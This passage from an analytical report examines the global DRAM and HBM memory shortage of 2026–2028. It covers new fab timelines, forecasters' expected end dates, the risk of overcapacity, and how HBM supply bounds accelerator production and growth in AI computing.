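| SK Hynix Yongin Y2 and Cheongju M17, South Korea | Volume production in 2028–2029 at the earliest | Memory wafers |
| SK Hynix Indiana, United States | Volume production in 2028–2029 at the earliest | HBM packaging |

The Yongin date is well supported. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산* (이, 2026) reported in November that the first phase of Y1 was 85% complete and that the first cleanroom would open in February 2027. *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026) attributed the figure of 20,000 wafers to industry sources. Micron's dates appear in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more* (Sean, 2026). The date for Samsung's P5 is the weakest in the table because it comes from Borecraft, not Samsung.

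In August, SK Hynix's board approved about 54 trillion won for its Y2 plant in Yongin and M17 plant in Cheongju (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, expects volume production at those plants and at SK Hynix's Indiana site to start no earlier than 2028 to 2029. SK Hynix announced the Indiana site as a packaging plant, so it would stack DRAM dies made elsewhere and wouldn't relieve a wafer shortage.

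China's CXMT is more likely to ease the shortage of ordinary DRAM than to supply HBM for Nvidia's newest GPUs. Patel and colleagues expected it to begin mass-producing HBM2, which is several generations behind HBM4, in the first half of 2025, and to match Micron's capacity for making through-silicon vias by the end of that year. But TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* notes that restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit Chinese suppliers.

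### Why a plant takes years

Builders must put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom before engineers can install the machines and adjust them until enough dies work. M15X took two years to be ready for equipment. At Yongin, the first production wafers will come eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens. The machines also have long lead times, according to TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026).

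HBM takes even longer to reach a customer because the maker has to stack and test the dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, assumes that HBM goes into an accelerator's package about eight weeks before the designer sells the finished chip. Yongin's first wafers will therefore mostly go into accelerators sold in 2028.

Yongin's first 20,000 wafers a month would add little to the world's DRAM supply but would be useful for AI chips. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a 3 GB die covers 150 square millimeters, so a 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 470. Defects and incomplete dies at the edge might reduce that to 300. At 300 dies per wafer, Yongin would produce 6 million dies a month, enough for 62,500 GPUs with 96 dies each, or about 870 Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia was shipping just over 1,000 of those racks a month in December. SK Hynix may well use some of the wafers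 for server memory instead, since that currently earns more.

Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* that SK Hynix said in June it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three Korean sites over the coming decades and finish the Yongin cluster 12 years sooner than planned. The company warned that even this wouldn't meet the demand it projects. The 54 trillion won approved in August is about 5% of the total, so most of the spending is still only planned.

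### More memory from existing plants

Memory makers can increase output sooner by getting more bits from each wafer. A newer manufacturing process packs more cells into the same area, but SemiAnalysis explains that yields usually start low and that a factory can lose some wafer capacity while it replaces equipment. As yields improve, each wafer produces substantially more bits.

TrendForce forecast in July that new plants and newer processes will together add 24% to the supply of DRAM bits in 2027. The Yongin and Idaho plants will contribute little that year, so most of the increase will probably come from M15X and from plants that were already running.

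Better stacking also increases supply. If the success rate of each bond rises from 99% to 99.5%, the share of 12-Hi stacks that work rises from 89% to 94%, so the same number of dies yields 6% more working stacks.

HBM will use up part of these gains. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates how much of the three largest makers' DRAM goes into HBM at the end of each year.

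| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Wafers per bit, relative to other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, gives some outside support for Micron's ratio of about three to one, but not for its claim that the ratio is heading toward four. Rounding alone could move the 2026 figure to 2.7 or 3.0. At a ratio of 2.9, raising HBM's share of wafers from 22% to 30% reduces the industry's total bit output by about 6%.

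The growth in HBM also depends heavily on Samsung. UBS expects the company to overtake SK Hynix in 2027, with 41% of HBM bits against SK Hynix's 39% and Micron's 20% (권, 2026, *UBS "삼성전자, 내년 SK하이닉스 제치고 HBM 1위 전망"*). Samsung's P5 plant is not due until 2028, so that output has to come from its existing plants. If Samsung delivered a fifth less than UBS expects, total HBM supply would be about 8% below the forecast.

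### When forecasters expect the shortage to end

In every forecast, the shortage lasts at least until the end of 2027. The forecasts differ about 2028 and beyond, and the latest end date comes from a company that sells memory.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected duration | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | October 2025 | HBM short through 2027 | Sells memory |
| SK Hynix | 2026 | Until 2030 | Sells memory |
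| Two memory makers, relayed by Lip-Bu Tan | February 2026 | No relief until 2028 | Sell memory |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | June 2026 | Several more years | Buys memory |
| IDC | June 2026 | Beyond 2027 in key segments | Sells market research |
| IEA | June 2026 | HBM short until at least the end of 2027 | None in this market |
| UBS | July 2026 | Until the second quarter of 2028 | Advises investors |
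| TrendForce | November 2026 | Through 2027 | Sells market research |

SK Hynix moved its forecast date by three years within about a year, although the earlier forecast covered only HBM. Predicting a long shortage also helps the company justify its building plans to shareholders. Huang's view, reported by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, is more informative because a buyer normally doesn't want to encourage suppliers to hold out for high prices. But it appeared alongside news of Nvidia's cooperation with SK Hynix, and a warning of scarcity makes such a deal look wise. IDC (2026) blames the shortage partly on memory makers' deliberate restraint, which suppliers have little reason to mention.

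Zafar (2026), in *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply*, reports that UBS expects DRAM demand to grow 36.2% in 2027 and supply to grow 19.3%. If supply had matched demand in 2026, it would cover 88% of demand in 2027, or 91% using TrendForce's figure of 24% for supply growth.

To close the UBS gap in 2028, supply would have to rise about 14% relative to demand. Supply would therefore have to grow 26% if demand grows 10%, or 55% if demand grows as fast as in 2027. SK Hynix plans to double its capacity in five years, which is 15% a year before any gain from denser dies. It therefore seems that the shortage will end in mid-2028 only if demand slows sharply, either because AI companies spend less or because high prices drive other buyers away.

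Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports a much larger gap for HBM at the end of 2027, citing analysts' estimates from Nikkei Asia. UBS expects HBM demand to grow 77% that year, and TrendForce expects shipments to grow 50% to 60%. At those rates, supply would fall to 60% of demand only if it was already about 70% of demand in 2026. Some of the gap could come from buyers ordering more than they need.

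Revenue forecasts suggest that analysts disagree about memory prices in 2027. In August, Gartner (2026), a market research firm, predicted that worldwide memory revenue would rise 28%, from $837 billion in 2026 to $1,076 billion in 2027. UBS expected a rise of 77%, to $1,760 billion. If the volume of memory sold grows by 20% to 25%, Gartner's forecast implies that the average price in 2027 will be close to the 2026 average. Because prices climbed throughout 2026, they would then have to fall below their end-of-2026 level at some point in 2027. The comparison is rough because both totals include flash.

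### The risk of overcapacity

Memory forecasts can be badly wrong even a short time ahead. In late November 2018, the industry's statistics body, WSTS, predicted that memory revenue would fall 0.3% in 2019. It fell 32.6%, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. Howell also mentions the risk of future overcapacity in the analysis for CSIS.

Slow construction makes such slumps more likely. With memory prices at record highs in 2026, manufacturers are deciding on plants that will produce in volume in 2028 or 2029. Several plants are due to start production at about the same time, and none of the manufacturers knows how much memory AI companies will be buying by then. High profits, such as Micron's 87% gross margin in its latest quarter, give each manufacturer a reason to build regardless of what the others do.

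SemiAnalysis adds that memory makers keep moving to denser processes when demand weakens, so the supply of bits can keep growing well into a downturn. By then, the makers have already spent the money on plants and equipment.

If UBS is right about 2027 and supply then grows 30% in 2028, whether the shortage ends that year will depend on demand. If demand grows 10%, the market would end the year with a surplus of about 4%. If demand grows 36% again, supply would still fall 16% short of demand.

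Memory makers have taken some precautions in case orders weaken. SK Hynix's finance chief said in October that the company would bring forward construction of its new plants but open their cleanrooms in stages (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*). This lets the company delay buying the machines, which cost far more than the empty building.

Customer deposits offer less protection than their size suggests. Sean reports that Micron's long-term customer contract liabilities, which are mostly advance payments, reached $12.9 billion in September. Micron's revenue that quarter was $54.2 billion, so the liabilities equal about three weeks of revenue. The contracts may commit customers to buy much more, but a customer in trouble can try to renegotiate.

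A memory surplus before 2028 would have to come from a fall in demand, because the large new plants won't be running yet. It would make servers cheaper for data-center owners, except owners that had already agreed to buy memory at high prices.

### An upper bound on the number of accelerators

HBM supply sets a ceiling on how many accelerators the industry can make:

accelerators ≤ HBM output ÷ memory per accelerator.

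UBS estimated in July that HBM demand would rise 90% to 33.1 billion gigabits in 2026 and reach 58.7 billion in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *瑞银：预计2026年高带宽内存（HBM）需求将同比增长90%，2027年将再增长77%*. At eight gigabits per gigabyte, that is 4.14 billion and 7.34 billion gigabytes.

These are estimates of demand, and actual output is likely to be lower in a shortage. The table nevertheless uses the 2026 estimate as output. Its 2027 output figure is the 2026 figure plus TrendForce's forecast growth in shipments, and it also shows UBS's 2027 demand estimate for comparison. The conversion from chips to gigawatts uses an assumed 3 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of CPUs, networking and cooling, or 216 kilowatts for a rack of 72.

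| Year and estimate | HBM (billion GB) | Accelerators at 288 GB | Accelerators at 192 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, UBS | 4.14 | 14.4 million (43 GW) | 21.5 million (65 GW) |
| 2027, 50% growth | 6.21 | 21.5 million (65 GW) | 32.3 million (97 GW) |
| 2027, 60% growth | 6.62 | 23.0 million (69 GW) | 34.5 million (103 GW) |
| 2027, UBS demand | 7.34 | 25.5 million (76 GW) | 38.2 million (115 GW) |

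Cutting memory per accelerator from 288 GB to 192 GB lets the HBM supply support as many additional accelerators as a year of HBM growth at TrendForce's lower rate would. The 192 GB column is hypothetical for 2026 but could apply to part of 2027, since Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of that year (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

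By the same calculation, keeping larger stacks would reduce the number of accelerators Nvidia could supply. In June, TrendForce still expected Rubin Ultra to have 384 GB of HBM. If every accelerator sold in 2027 had that much, HBM supply growth of 50% to 60% would be enough for only 12% to 20% more accelerators than in 2026 at 288 GB each. At 192 GB each, it would be enough for 125% to 140% more.

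### Which assumptions matter most

The bound assumes that all HBM ends up in working accelerators within the same year, that every accelerator has the same amount of memory, and that nothing else is in short supply. Changing one assumption at a time for 2026 gives the following results.

| Change | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None (288 GB, 3 kW) | 14.4 million | 43 GW |
| 10% of HBM fails or stays in stock | 12.9 million | 39 GW |
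| HBM reaches buyers eight weeks later | 13.0 million | 39 GW |
| 432 GB each, as in AMD's MI455X | 9.6 million | 29 GW |
| 192 GB each | 21.5 million | 65 GW |
| 1.5 kW each | 14.4 million | 22 GW |

The number of accelerators that the memory supply can support depends most on the memory in each one, and more than doubles if that falls from 432 GB to 192 GB. Their total power in gigawatts depends about as much on the power of each accelerator as on its memory. Waste, stocks and delays have smaller but not negligible effects. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026 and assumes that the part meant for data-center GPUs was mainly HBM. That part was worth roughly $3 billion, about 8% of the year's HBM sales.

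The UBS estimate is uncertain too. It implies that memory makers sold 2.18 billion GB of HBM in 2025. Epoch AI puts that year's HBM sales at about $35 billion, which works out to $16 per gigabyte. That is close to the HBM4 price of $17 in Hart's report, so the estimate is plausible. But most HBM sold in 2025 was HBM3E, which is probably cheaper. If so, the makers sold more gigabytes than UBS implies, and the true ceiling is higher.

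Data on chips already sold suggest that the gigawatt figures are too high. The same method gives 7.6 million accelerators and 23 GW for 2025 alone. But in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips in its sales database needed a little over 10 GW, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Many of those chips draw much less than 3 kilowatts, and some of the HBM bought in 2025 was still in unfinished products. A realistic figure for 2026 may be closer to the table's 22 GW than to its 43 GW.

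HBM is also only part of the memory an AI rack needs. A Vera Rubin rack with the smaller modules has 384 GB of LPDDR5X CPU memory per GPU, which is more than its HBM. If all 14.4 million accelerators came with that much, they would need 5.5 billion GB. UBS's HBM figure and TrendForce's 9% figure for HBM's share of DRAM bits together imply a total DRAM supply of about 46 billion GB, so the CPU memory would take 13% of the non-HBM supply. With the larger modules Nvidia originally planned, it would take 26%. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers would have to share the rest, and Nvidia's allocation of low-power DRAM for 2027 is already well short of what it wants. CPU memory could therefore run out before HBM does.

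### Has growth in AI computing slowed?

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That slowdown came before the memory shortage. Epoch AI describes 2023 as an unusual surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by Nvidia's new H100.

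The latest single-year figure for growth in the total computing power of all AI chips is 2.6-fold, about what one would expect without any effect from memory. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the total grows at the same rate. Comparing the latest figure with an older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 could mislead, because the longer average includes the surge of 2023.

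Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the following quarter, which these data don't cover.

The series is too short to show a moderate effect. Memory became scarce in the last quarter of 2025, and HBM goes into a chip about two months before the sale, so any effect should start to appear in early 2026. That leaves about two quarters of data. If growth had dropped from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, sales after two quarters would be 11% below the old trend. Epoch AI's estimates for a single quarter can have a wider margin of error than that. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold 551,000 H100 and H200 chips in early 2024, with a range of 467,000 to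 647,000. Errors that affect every quarter equally would cancel out, but a slowdown of this size could still go unnoticed.

There is also no clear pre-shortage period for comparison. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that advanced packaging and HBM were already the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, so the 2.5-fold trend may include some effect of scarce HBM from the start.

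Sales of custom chips show no sign of slowing. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second quarter, and their total computing power doubled. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221% in a year and that the company expected 236% growth in the next quarter. But one supplier can grow this fast by taking a larger share of limited HBM, so Broadcom's growth doesn't show that the whole industry has enough.

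A larger problem is that Epoch AI's main series doesn't measure memory. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents by its maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI cautions that chips with the same rating can differ in memory capacity and bandwidth. A Rubin Ultra with 192 GB would count the same as one with 384 GB. If the shortage mainly leads designers to put less memory in each chip, the series could keep growing at the same rate.

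Computing power has already been growing faster than HBM supply. The two are related by

growth in computing = growth in HBM × growth in computing per gigabyte of HBM.

HBM supply is expected to grow 1.9-fold in 2026, so computing can grow 2.5-fold only if each gigabyte supports about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. In 2027, HBM supply is expected to grow 1.5- to 1.6-fold, so the same growth in computing would require each gigabyte to support 1.6 to 1.7 times as much. Cutting the memory per chip from 288 GB to 192 GB would by itself increase computing per gigabyte 1.5-fold, and faster processors could provide the rest.

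Chips already on the market differ widely in how much computing they provide per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Epoch AI's data, an AMD MI300X counts as 1.32 H100s and has 192 GB of HBM, or 145 GB per H100 equivalent. Google's TPU v6e counts as 0.93 H100s and has 32 GB, or 34 GB per H100 equivalent. The TPU therefore provides about four times as much computing per gigabyte, though each one can hold only a small part of a large model.

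Epoch AI's measure of the capacity to run AI agents accounts for how well chips run models as well as their arithmetic speed. In November, it estimated that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power, largely because of newer chips. A single yearly figure can't show a change in the trend, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. This measure is still better than computing power for detecting an effect of the shortage, because a chip with less memory can serve fewer agents at once.
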